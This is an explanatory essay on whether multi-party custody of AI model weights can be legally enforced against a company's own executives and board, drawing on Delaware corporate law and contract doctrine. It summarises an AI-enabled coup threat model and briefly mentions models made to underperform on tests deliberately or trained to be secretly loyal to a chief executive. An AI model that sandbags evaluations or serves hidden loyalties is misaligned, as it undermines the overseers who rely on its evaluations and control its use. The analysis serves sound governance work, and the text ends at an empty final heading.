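# Legal enforceability of AI weight custody against a company's own leadership

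## Weight custody and what it means to enforce it against company leaders

Weight custody is an arrangement under which an AI company needs the agreement of several people or bodies, called custodians, to use or move the weights of its strongest model. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. The arrangement is meant to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from using or copying the model alone. But the company sets it up itself, and the people it should restrain often have the authority to change it. No court appears to have ruled on whether contracts, corporate charters, trusts or regulation can hold them to it. An answer has to come from US company law (mainly Delaware's), AI companies' governance documents, and similar disputes in other industries.

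### Weights and the three-of-five rule

Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defense think tank RUSI, distinguishes closed models, which outsiders reach only through an interface the developer controls, from open ones, whose weights anyone can download and then run, inspect or fine-tune (train further). An insider who takes a copy of a closed model is in the same position as someone who downloads an open one, and can probably train the safeguards away. Copying is also very hard to undo. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, wrote in 2026 that a model whose weights are out is "beyond anyone's power to withdraw". Someone holding a secret copy might still hand it back, but nobody could easily confirm that it was the only one.

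Under a three-of-five rule, the company divides the power to unlock the weights among five custodians, at least three of whom must act together. An executive who wants to use the model outside the rules must therefore win over three people. The company can still unlock the model if two custodians fall ill or lose their keys. A five-of-five rule would give every custodian a veto, but a single lost key would lock the company out of its main asset. Any such rule protects only the copies held under the arrangement. It does not cover an old backup kept elsewhere or a successor model that the company trains and never hands over.

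### Why guard against a company's own leaders

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the best-known case for treating leaders as a threat in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe several ways in which a small group could use AI to take over a country. The one that bears most directly on custody starts from exclusive access to the strongest systems, and it goes roughly like this:

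1. AI systems will come to surpass top human experts in the skills that help in seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offense. They will also be numerous. If by 2030 such a system needs no more computation than a human brain, the authors estimate, one project could run between 1 and 10 billion copies.
2. Few projects will have systems like these. Training costs keep rising, a company whose AI automates AI research could pull far ahead of its rivals, and governments may merge projects for the sake of security.
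3. Within those projects, access will shrink to a handful of people. Companies will restrict dangerous capabilities, but a chief executive can demand an exemption, citing productivity or legal liability. Researchers need access today because they do the work, and they will lose that claim as AI systems replace them.
4. The people with access can hide how much they have. When the authors wrote, in April 2025, no rule made developers disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. Leaders could also have a model underperform on tests deliberately.
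5. A large enough hidden advantage converts into power over a state, through weapons built in secret, through hacked military systems, or through better political strategy than anyone else can muster. The force involved need not be large, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

The risk depends on exclusive control, because many groups with equally strong systems could keep one another in check. Weight custody is aimed at the third step. It leaves the company with a very powerful model but is meant to keep control of that model from narrowing to one or two people.

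The main doubt concerns the last step, and Davidson shares it. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he called a company-led coup "more of a speculative idea" than one led by a head of state, because it has so little historical precedent. The nearest cases are rich US firms operating in poor countries, such as the fruit company behind the phrase "banana republic". As far as he knows, arms makers have never tried it. They would need soldiers, who are loyal to the law, to use the weapons, and they would have to collude with competing suppliers. Davidson expects AI to weaken both obstacles. Still, an automated military would probably consist of hundreds of different AI systems in different equipment, and he thinks keeping hidden control over all of them might not be feasible.

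He also raised the possibility that stored weights could later expose a plotter. If a company trained a model to be secretly loyal to its chief executive, someone could invent a better test five years later, run it on the stored weights, and discover the loyalty. A careful plotter would therefore want sole control of the old weights too, so that nobody else could examine them. If outside custodians had to agree before anyone moved or deleted those weights, they would be protecting evidence as well as preventing misuse.

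These doubts make the coup seem less likely but barely affect the claims about access. Davidson was more confident that companies will have exclusive access to their own systems by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene to get it. The legal problem also arises without a coup, because an executive who took the weights to start a rival firm or get around a regulator would raise the same questions about who may stop them.

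Forethought recommends security that holds against even the most senior insiders, including multi-party permissions for access to versions of a model without safeguards. It acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures, but replies that many leaders may be opportunists who would take power if the chance arose but would not dismantle a working system to get it. It also observes that laws are hard to establish and hard to remove, while internal company policies are easier to establish and easier to remove. A custody arrangement that exists only as company policy is therefore easier for a leader to undo, and the legal question is how close it can come to being as hard to remove as a law.

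### What frontier companies do now

Published security documents from the leading companies describe approval by more than one person, but not by anyone outside the company. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, an early statement of the idea, describes an arrangement in which nobody has standing access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access asks a coworker for time-limited access and gives a business reason. That coworker presumably answers to the same chief executive.

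Anthropic reported two-party authorization for access to weights in May 2025, when it activated a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. The same standard excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined broadly as anyone who had lasting access to the systems that process weights or could request temporary access. An executive who could request access was therefore outside the standard's scope. Anthropic has since revised the underlying policy, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. An April 2026 revision let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but did not give the Trust power over the weights.

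Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated on October 19, 2026, also sets a January 2027 target for keeping central records of all the company's critical AI development and using AI to search them for worrying behavior by insiders, human or AI. These records could show afterward that someone had taken the weights, but they would not by themselves prevent it. The company describes its roadmap goals as "subject to change".

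OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists encryption, detailed logging and "multi-party approval" among the protections for unreleased weights. It does not identify the approvers or mention any from outside the company. Executives are among those who may propose updates, and the company's legal department determines which updates the framework needs. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and to the board of an Irish subsidiary, "for oversight". OpenAI then publishes them within 30 days, so a weaker rule could be in force for a month before the public learned of it. In a 2025 statement on security for its projects with foreign governments, OpenAI promised that nobody would gain access to its models "without our direct approval". That promise is a sensible safeguard against spies and thieves, but it leaves decisions about access entirely with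 the company.

The industry's usual definition of the problem helps explain the gap. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the AI evaluation group METR, describes weight security as keeping weights from "unauthorized actors". That description doesn't cover a chief executive who has the power to authorize access.

None of these documents mentions an outside custodian. A company may still have one, because companies keep security details private, and Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap it publishes. But outsiders would get little reassurance from custody they didn't know about, and they could hardly help enforce it.

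Older promises about weight security have a poor public record. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed a set of commitments beginning in 2023. They broke the commitment on weights into three yes-or-no questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a program to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the weights to relevant staff. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the item. The average score was 17%, the lowest of all eight commitments. Eleven companies scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft led with two points out of three. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit 17%.)

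The figure measures disclosure, so a company that has excellent security but discloses nothing about it scores zero. Some of the eleven also barely develop models, and Wang and colleagues doubt that the commitment suited them. The study does show that outsiders mostly could not tell whether companies had kept their word. Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary commitments carry no penalty for noncompliance and that nobody set up a way to monitor these. The three questions also don't cover leadership, so a company could earn full marks even if its chief executive copied the weights at will.

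### Who decides what in a US company

In a Delaware company, the executives run the business day to day and answer to the board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss them. The board has authority over all the company's affairs, including the weights, unless something limits that authority. Stockholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers, but they do not manage the business.

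A company's charter and bylaws set its internal rules. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the highest internal document and is filed with the state. Changing it ordinarily takes both a board resolution and a stockholder vote. The bylaws are easier to change. Stockholders can amend them, and so can the board if the charter gives it that power. These checks depend on the board and the stockholders being different people with different interests. A founder with most of the votes can choose the directors and also carry the stockholder vote, so "leadership" here includes controlling stockholders as well as executives and directors.

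Some AI companies are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. OpenAI became one in a restructuring that the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed after securing 20 concessions, by the count of the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group considers the most important concession to be the requirement that directors consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions. Such a duty limits the reasons directors may act on but does not remove their control over the weights.

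The rest of this section uses three legal terms. A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce, usually by making the party that breaks it pay. In a trust, one person, the trustee, holds property and must manage it for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. An injunction is a court order to do or not do something, and a person who disobeys it risks punishment for contempt of court.

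### The example company and its three moves

A hypothetical Delaware public benefit corporation has one model far stronger than the rest. Five custodians, none of them an employee, director or stockholder, share control of its weights. The company's systems will run the model for a new purpose, or copy its weights, only after three of the five approve. This works for some years, until the leadership decides it wants to end the custodians' control over the weights. It has three ways to do so.

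(a) It can dissolve the arrangement lawfully. The board might end the custody agreement under its termination clause, or the board and stockholders might amend the charter to delete the arrangement. Nobody breaks a rule, so a custodian who objects has no breach to complain of. The legal question is who has the power to change the arrangement, by what vote, and whether its creators could make that change difficult or impossible for their successors.

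(b) The leadership can keep the arrangement and replace the custodians with loyal ones. There are still five custodians, and three must still approve, so the leadership needs only three friends among them. It can appoint them after letting terms expire or using a removal clause. A reader of the post accompanying the report *AI-enabled coups* foresaw something similar, a "cynical world" in which people guard against AI coups by installing their allies to supervise the labs. The law has to settle who can appoint and remove custodians, and whether a court will examine the reason for a formally correct appointment.

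(c) It can ignore the arrangement and take the weights. For example, an executive might tell an engineer to copy them from a backup, or have staff disable the approval system. If the arrangement binds the company, this is clearly a breach, but enforcing the arrangement is harder. Somebody has to find out about the breach, and that person needs standing, the legal right to bring the claim. The court must then be able to issue an order that would still help, and do so before the copy is in use somewhere else.

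The moves also affect one another. If the leadership can dissolve the arrangement with a single board vote, it has no reason to break any rule. If strict drafting rules out (a) and (b), a determined leadership is left with (c), where the outcome depends more on how well the technical controls work and how quickly a judge can act than on the wording of the documents.

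## Whether a board can bind itself and later boards

A board that sets up weight custody may want to promise that neither it nor any later board will dissolve the arrangement. Delaware law makes such a promise hard to enforce. Section 141(a) of the state's General Corporation Law provides that a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. An ordinary contract is not part of the statute or the charter, so if directors use one to give up a decision that belongs to the board, a court may refuse to enforce the promise, even against the directors who made it.

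Stockholders elect directors to use their own judgment for the company. A promise never to change the custody arrangement would bind later directors to a decision about the company's main asset, even if stockholders had since voted out the directors who made it. But every contract limits what a board can do next. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court observed that a board that has decided to make bricks is less free to make bottles, but has not abdicated its role by choosing. It is hard to tell which promises go too far.

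### From Abercrombie to Quickturn

The fullest survey of the cases is in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024), by J. Travis Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery. The modern line of cases begins with *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956). Six stockholders who together could name eight directors, a majority of the board, agreed that their eight would vote as a block. If seven of the eight agreed on a position, all eight had to vote for it. Otherwise, an arbitrator would decide. The stockholders also promised to remove any of their directors who did not vote with the block.

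Chancellor Seitz, the head of the Court of Chancery, held the voting provision invalid. One stockholder, Ralph Davies, was also a director and had promised his own vote. The other directors had promised nothing, but the threat of removal pressured them to vote the same way. Seitz refused to enforce agreements that, to a large extent, stop directors from deciding management questions for themselves. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in 1957 because the agreement was an improperly formed voting trust. It did not rule on Seitz's test in that case, but has endorsed it in others.

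A requirement that seven of eight people agree resembles one that three of five custodians agree, but custodians can only refuse to unlock the weights. They cannot tell directors how to vote. The next two cases concerned the power to stop a board from acting, and in both, the people who had tried to restrict the board lost.

A poison pill lets existing stockholders buy new shares cheaply once a hostile bidder acquires more than a set stake, which makes the takeover prohibitively expensive. The board can cancel the pill, so a bidder often tries to get directors elected who will cancel it. The pill in *Carmody v. Toll Brothers* (1998) had a "dead hand" feature, under which only the directors who had adopted it, or successors they had picked, could cancel it. Vice Chancellor Jacobs allowed a challenge under section 141(a) to go forward because the feature would leave a newly elected board unable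 to protect the company fully in one of its most important transactions. He was ruling on an early motion, so he decided only that the claim might succeed.

*Quickturn v. Shapiro*, later that year, involved a milder restriction. Quickturn's board, facing a hostile bid, adopted a pill that a newly elected board could not cancel for six months if doing so would help the bidder. The Delaware Supreme Court held the delay invalid. The delay limited only the board's power over a possible sale of the company, but the court considered that power fundamentally important to stockholders. Any such limit had to be in the charter, and Quickturn's charter contained none.

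*Quickturn* makes it harder to defend a custody promise as narrow or temporary. Custody would have to last much longer than the six months at issue in that case to be useful, and for a company built around one model, control of the weights may matter as much as a sale. Supporters of custody could reply that the incumbents in the poison pill cases were protecting their own jobs from an election, whereas custody keeps nobody in office and restrains the directors who adopt it as much as their successors.

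That distinction is fair, but courts have also applied the rule outside takeovers. In *Chapin v. Benwood Foundation* (1979), the four trustees of a nonstock corporation, who served as its directors, had agreed in advance who would succeed each of them. Three of them later voted to rescind the agreement, and the trustees asked the court to declare that the agreement could never have bound them, which it did. An AI company's leadership could make the same argument about its own custody agreement. The leadership would still have to show that the agreement was invalid from the start, because directors have no "Houdini-like powers to escape from valid contracts", in the words of a 2017 decision that Laster quotes.

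### The Moelis decision and its test

*Moelis* concerned an investment bank and its founder, Ken Moelis. In April 2014, the day before its shares began trading, the bank signed an agreement with Moelis and three of his affiliates. The agreement required the board to get his prior written approval for 18 kinds of action, including borrowing more than $20 million, adopting the annual budget, and appointing or removing senior officers. Other provisions were meant to keep his chosen candidates in a majority of board seats. His share of the votes fell from 96.8% after the public offering to 40.4% by the time of the ruling, but the agreement still gave him a say over almost everything the board did.

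A pension fund that owned stock sued in March 2023. The company replied that all contracts restrict boards, so a court could not strike down this one without endangering the rest. Laster compared the argument to the puzzle about a heap of wheat. Nobody can say which grain turns a few grains into a heap, but people still recognize heaps. Every earlier successful challenge under section 141(a) had concerned a company's internal governance, not an ordinary commercial contract such as a supply agreement or a loan.

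Laster therefore used a two-step test. A court first decides whether the disputed provision is part of a governance arrangement by looking for seven signs, none of them essential. If it is not, the inquiry ends. Otherwise, the court applies the *Abercrombie* test and asks whether the provision substantially limits the directors' freedom to decide.

Laster held that the 18 approval rights, taken together, were invalid, as were several provisions on board seats and committees. Moelis kept the right to propose candidates and have the company nominate them. The company had argued that Moelis held only a veto and had never used it. Laster replied with a line from a law review article, "the power to review is the power to decide", and added that a veto may go unused because directors have stopped proposing what its holder would refuse. Both replies would count against custodians. But Laster ruled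 on the 18 rights as a package and left open whether a smaller set might be valid, and a custody agreement might contain only one such right.

The Delaware court in *Sample v. Morgan* (2007) was more permissive. A company had promised the buyer of a large block of its stock that it would issue no more shares for five years without the buyer's consent. The court dismissed the section 141(a) claim, reasoning that a board that signs a contract is using its authority, not giving it up. It would have reviewed such promises under directors' duties of care and loyalty instead. Laster treated *Sample* as the lone exception, but a lawyer defending a custody agreement would cite it.

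### What the Delaware Supreme Court left undecided

On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* judgment because the fund had sued too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). Almost nine years had passed since the signing, and the doctrine of laches bars claims brought after an unreasonable delay. Laches applied because the court considered the provisions at most voidable, meaning that they stood until someone challenged them successfully and in time. *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026) explains that this classification depends on whether the company had any lawful means of reaching the same result. The company could have done so by putting the vetoes in its charter. Law professor Ann Lipton called this reasoning "unsatisfying" in Bloomberg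 Government's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits*, because it did not distinguish between the different documents a company can use to grant a veto.

The Delaware Supreme Court did not decide whether the provisions were valid under section 141(a). It also did not address the substance of a 2024 amendment that the legislature had passed in response to Laster's ruling, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026). Laster's judgment no longer stands, but the Supreme Court neither approved nor rejected the distinction between governance and commerce. *Abercrombie* was also reversed on appeal for an unrelated reason, and its test survived. *Quickturn*, a Supreme Court decision, still binds the lower courts.

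Since a charter can contain a veto over the use of an asset, a court would probably consider an improper custody veto voidable too. A stockholder might then be too late to sue over an agreement that had run for years unchallenged. It is less clear whether the delay would also stop the company, if custodians sued it, from arguing that its promise was never valid.

Custodians might also face a new legal challenge the first time they refused a request. In *BRP Group, Inc. v. Ruby Wagner*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided after *Moelis*, a stockholder conceded that her general challenge to a set of consent rights came too late, but she still challenged how the rights operated in practice. The court rejected that second challenge because she had not alleged that anyone had ever used the rights. If custodians blocked a launch, a stockholder could allege that they had used theirs.

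### What section 122(18) allows

The 2024 amendment, section 122(18), took effect on August 1 of that year and does not apply to lawsuits already pending then. As enacted in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), it lets a company contract with current or prospective stockholders "notwithstanding" section 141(a). It also covers contracts with beneficial owners, who own shares through someone else, such as a broker. The company may promise not to take specified actions, or to take them only with the approval of specified people or bodies. It may also promise that others, including its own board, will or will not take specified actions. The board sets the minimum the company must receive in return, which can be as little as a stockholder's promise to do something. A new agreement like Moelis's would have express statutory support.

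A promise made under this power is unenforceable against the company if it conflicts with the charter, or if Delaware law would forbid it even in the charter. The legislature made one exception, which allows these contracts to send disputes to arbitration or to courts outside Delaware. A board and a friendly majority of stockholders might escape a custody promise by amending the charter to contradict it, then arguing that the promise had become unenforceable. A careful draft would require the custodians' approval for any such amendment, though it is uncertain how far a court would let that requirement restrain the stockholders' vote.

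Directors also keep their fiduciary duties, the duties of care and loyalty they owe the company and its stockholders. Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* cautions that the amendment settles whether such agreements are valid on their face but does not protect everything directors do under them. A stockholder could still argue, for example, that a board accepted a custodian's refusal for selfish reasons. The company can also break a valid promise if it is willing to face the remedies for breach of contract.

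### A custodian with no shares, or one

The five custodians in the example company own no stock, so section 122(18) does not cover a contract between them and the company. The contract can still be valid, but it must pass the older tests under section 141(a). Leaders might argue that the legislature, by naming stockholders, chose not to let companies give governance rights to anyone else. Custodians could answer that the legislature was correcting the effects of *Moelis*, a case about a stockholder, and had no reason to mention contracts with outsiders, which courts had seldom questioned.

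A company could bring custodians under section 122(18) indirectly by promising a stockholder, such as a large investor, that it will not copy the weights unless three of the five custodians approve. The statute provides that the people whose approval a company may require "may include" directors and stockholders, which suggests that they may also be outsiders. But the promise would belong to the investor, who could agree to cancel it. If the leadership controlled the investor or bought it out, the custodians would lose their protection unless the contract gave them their own right to enforce the promise. No court appears to have decided whether the section would support that right.

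Alternatively, the company could give each custodian one share, since the section sets no minimum holding. In a LinkedIn post, *What Do You See In Section 122(18)?*, Laster read the section broadly enough to cover an employee who receives a stock option, because that person is a prospective stockholder. On that reading, a custodian with one share, or even a right to receive one, would seem to qualify.

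The statute covers contracts with stockholders "in its or their capacity as such", and a judge might regard the custodian's share as a pretext because the custodian is there to guard weights, not to invest. The custodian's best reply is that Delaware courts read the corporation statute literally and let companies choose among its forms, even when one form achieves what another cannot. Laster made that point against Moelis, who could have had most of the same vetoes through a single specially created share. Holding one share would therefore probably help, and it would hardly affect a custodian's independence. The agreement should describe the veto as a right the custodian holds as a stockholder, and provide that the veto continues if a later merger cashes out the share. Even then, the custodian would be relying on an untested reading of the statute.

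### Two drafts for the example company

Suppose the example company's lawyers prepare two agreements, both with custodians who own no shares. The first is a narrow security service. The company pays the custodians for three years to hold parts of the key. They must unlock the weights for any request that meets a written checklist: the right officers have signed, the destination is an approved data center, and logging is on. The board can change the checklist or end the contract on 90 days' notice.

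Under the second draft, neither the board nor the company may run the model for a new purpose, or copy, move or delete its weights, unless three custodians agree. The custodians may refuse whenever they think a request is unsafe. The agreement has no end date, and the company can end it only with the same three approvals.

| Laster's signs of a governance arrangement | Security service | Veto over all use |
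|---|---|---|
| It rests on a section of the corporation statute | No | No |
| The other parties are insiders | No | No |
| It controls how insiders may authorize the company's actions | Barely: custodians check that the company followed its own procedure | Yes |
| It has no evident commercial exchange | No: the company pays for a service | Mostly: any fee is small beside the control granted |
| Control is its purpose, not protection for a deal | No | Yes |
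| The usual remedy is a court order, not money | Probably not | Yes |
| It is long-lasting and hard to end | No | Yes |

The security service is very probably valid, because the board still decides every use of the model and the custodians only check how the company carries out those decisions. Laster found no section 141(a) decision that seriously questioned a provision of a commercial agreement. The best argument against the draft relies on *In re Bally's Grand* (1997), in which a holding company had given an outside manager "uninterrupted control" of its only asset, a casino. Vice Chancellor Jacobs let a stockholder challenge that contract under section 141(a). Custodians who stretched a vague checklist to block requests they disliked would begin to resemble the casino's manager. But the casino's board could not end its contract without a lawyer's opinion that its duties required it to,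 whereas the AI company's board can end its contract by giving notice. This freedom protects the draft in court but makes it weak as custody, because leaders could wait out the 90 days or rewrite the checklist the same day.

The veto has a reasonable defense. The custodians are outsiders, and the agreement covers only one asset, so the board can still borrow money, dismiss the chief executive or train another model. The law assigns to the board itself several of the decisions that courts have protected most firmly, such as setting the price in a merger, but not the daily use of a model. Directors could also argue that they exercised judgment in concluding that nobody, including themselves, should control such a model alone. *Sample* supports the view that the board was entitled to make that choice.

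The argument against it is stronger. Five of the seven signs point to governance, and in a company whose revenue comes from one model, a veto over every new use comes close to a veto over the business. *Bally's* shows that giving the veto to an outsider does not avoid the problem. In *ACE v. Capital Re* (1999), the Court of Chancery also doubted that a merger agreement could validly bar a board from talking to rival bidders unless its lawyer advised that its duties required it to. The board had handed over its judgment when it most needed to use it, and three custodians deciding whether the company may use its model would hold a similar power. The drafting adds to the risk because it forbids "the board" to act, and courts have consistently struck down governance provisions that do this. Changing the words to "the company" would help a little, but *Bally's* and *ACE* also involved promises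 of that kind.

The second draft would therefore probably fail if the leadership challenged it, because it is a bare contract with custodians who own no shares. Giving each custodian a share and rewriting the agreement under section 122(18) would improve its chances considerably. Putting the veto in the charter would be safer still, because section 141(a) itself allows the charter to limit the board's power. The lawyers could also narrow the veto to copying or moving the weights, for a fixed term of several years, which a court could more easily treat as protection for a security service. But the leadership could then run the model for any purpose on the company's own machines.

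## Custody agreements with outside parties

Even if a court would uphold the example company's custody agreement, contract law gives the leadership two ways to avoid it. The leadership can persuade the custodians to release the company, or it can break the company's promise and pay damages, which may be small because most of the people at risk never signed the agreement. The company can make both harder by giving an outsider a say over changes and having a neutral party hold the keys.

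### Ending the agreement by consent

The parties to a contract can agree to end it, so if the company and all five custodians agree to end custody, the company is released from its promise and nobody has committed a breach. They do not need a reason that would convince a judge. A clause forbidding amendments does not prevent this, because the same signatories can agree to delete it.

Changing a contract ordinarily requires every party's consent, so a single custodian could stop the leadership from ending the arrangement. But contracts with many parties often let a majority amend them, so that one absent or unreasonable person cannot block a necessary change. If three of the five custodians could approve amendments, the leadership could abolish custody with no more support than it needs to run the model once.

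The custodians also have little to lose by agreeing. The leadership could offer to pay the rest of their fees, protect them from lawsuits and promise that a better safeguard is coming. Unless the custodians owe a duty to somebody else, as a trustee does, they are free to accept.

### DeepMind's agreement with its owner

The London AI lab DeepMind tried something close to custody when it sold itself to Google for $600 million in January 2014. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article, that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement gave a panel, the Ethics Board, control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can handle intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. According to one source, the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal grounds for keeping that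 technology out of Google's sole control. The companies kept the panel's membership secret, but another source told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on it.

DeepMind's leaders kept negotiating for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Instead, an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

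The Review Agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board described in 2021 replaced the earlier one, or whether anyone broke a promise. Google became DeepMind's only shareholder, and a sole shareholder can ordinarily choose the directors who decide whether a company agrees to an amendment or sues over a breach. Requiring both parties to consent to changes therefore gives very little protection once one owns the other. The Ethics Board could have provided that protection only if the agreement required the board's consent to changes, and at least three of its members worked for a company that Google owned.

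Hodson thought the founders had other kinds of leverage. Many researchers felt more loyal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, than to Google, and Google did not want them to leave for Facebook or Apple. DeepMind also brought Google good publicity. But DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 and needed Google's money, and leverage that depends on a parent company's fear of losing staff is not legally enforceable.

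### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft were separate companies with opposing interests, so their agreement is a better test. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it only technology that fell short of AGI. The 36-page contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a news item published after the contract became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. VentureBeat reported OpenAI's position that the six directors of its nonprofit would decide when it had reached AGI. That decision would exclude the new system from Microsoft's license.

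A definition that vague gave whoever applied it a lot of power. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, and Fortune (2025) described the clause as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights. The companies rewrote it at least three times. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced the changes:

- An agreement from 2023, which The Information described the following year, tied AGI to money. OpenAI would reach it only with systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.
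- In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI. The same deal, as OpenAI (2025) announced it, extended Microsoft's license to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. A verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue.
- In April 2026, they made the license non-exclusive and fixed the revenue payments through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", in the words of OpenAI (2026).

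The April announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same. They are probably right, since the amendment removed the two main consequences that declaring AGI still had. Two months earlier, a joint statement from OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. That was presumably true when they published it, but it did not commit them to anything.

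The clause restrained both companies for almost seven years. Microsoft could not delete it alone and had to bargain for each change. In the October 2025 deal, for example, Microsoft supported OpenAI's restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. But the restraint lasted only while at least one of the two companies wanted to keep it. OpenAI's stated mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity, but the public was not a party to the contract and could not block changes to it. Neither company's announcement suggested that the expert panel had a say in whether its role continued. A group of custodians that existed only under an agreement between two companies would have the same weakness, because the companies could remove it as easily as they created it.

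The October 2025 terms left Microsoft with rights to OpenAI's model weights. For models meant only for research or internal use, those rights would last through 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. An AI company may have promised an investor similar rights before appointing a custodian, and a later custody agreement cannot cancel them. The investor would have to join the agreement or give up its access.

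### Giving an outsider rights that the parties cannot remove

A contract can give rights to someone who never signed it. The textbook chapter *Third-Party Rights* explains that in American law, a person whom the parties mean to benefit is an intended beneficiary and can enforce the promise. The example company and its custodians could name a safety nonprofit as an intended beneficiary of their agreement, which would give it a claim if the leadership took the weights. However, the signatories might be able to cancel the nonprofit's rights beforehand.

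Older authorities protected the beneficiary. In *The Law of Contracts*, Williston compared canceling a beneficiary's right to taking back a gift, and argued that once the right existed, nobody should extinguish it without the beneficiary's consent. It was harder to decide whether the right arose when the parties made the promise, when the beneficiary heard of it, or when the beneficiary accepted it. Illinois courts used to treat the right as fixed immediately, but the state's highest court abandoned that rule in 1997 because it restricted the parties' freedom to contract, according to a summary by the study site Casebriefs.

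The court adopted section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 311, the parties can normally change or cancel a beneficiary's right, but they lose that power if the contract makes the right irrevocable. They also lose it if, before learning of the change, the beneficiary does one of three things:

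1. It materially changes its position in justified reliance on the promise. The nonprofit might drop a campaign for regulation, for instance, because the company had promised custody.
2. It sues to enforce the promise.
3. It accepts the promise at the request of one of the parties.

Neither the Restatement nor Illinois's choice binds Delaware courts, but Delaware judges often consult the Restatement, and a careful lawyer can satisfy section 311 without much trouble. The agreement would make the nonprofit's right irrevocable, and the company would ask the nonprofit to accept in writing on the day of signing. Giving the right to "the public" instead would be much weaker, because a court would probably doubt that the parties meant to let every member of the public sue them.

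It is simpler to have the outsider sign as a full party. According to Page's *The Law Of Contracts*, two parties to a three-party agreement cannot change it to the third party's disadvantage. Page gave the example of a son who had contracted to support his father. After the father became insane, the son and the other children could not change the contract among themselves. By analogy, if the independent party to a custody agreement stopped functioning, the company and the custodians could not consent on its behalf. That protects the agreement but could also make it impossible to amend, so the agreement should name a successor to the independent party.

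### Breaking the promise and paying

A company can gain by breaking a promise even if nobody will release it from that promise. Courts in contract cases ordinarily try to put the injured party where it would have been if the company had performed, and they do not usually punish the company for breaching on purpose. Some economists defend deliberate breach when the company can compensate everyone it harms and still come out ahead, because the breach then leaves nobody worse off.

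That defense does not fit weight custody. Suppose each of the five custodians earns $400,000 a year, the agreement has three years to run, and the leadership expects to make $500 million from a use the custodians have refused. The custodians' most obvious loss is their remaining fees, $6 million in total. If the use has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm is $1 billion, twice the company's gain, but the company may owe only the $6 million. The public has no obvious loss to prove unless the catastrophe happens, and even then the victims have no contract with the company, which could not pay them all anyway.

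The parties could agree in advance on a larger sum. Courts enforce such terms, called liquidated damages, when the amount is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it, but they refuse to enforce a penalty. Because public harm is difficult to measure, the custodians could more easily defend a large figure. The company would answer that contract damages compensate only the parties, and that five custodians who lost $6 million in fees cannot reasonably collect $1 billion.

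A large payment would also give the custodians a reason to want a breach. The agreement could send the money to a charity instead, but the company could still challenge the amount as an unenforceable penalty. Either way, the company would pay, so its stockholders would bear most of the cost, and an executive who wanted the weights for personal power might not care. The custodians would therefore want specific performance, a court order requiring the company to keep its promise, and they would want the weights to stay locked while the court considered their request.

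### What an escrow holder does

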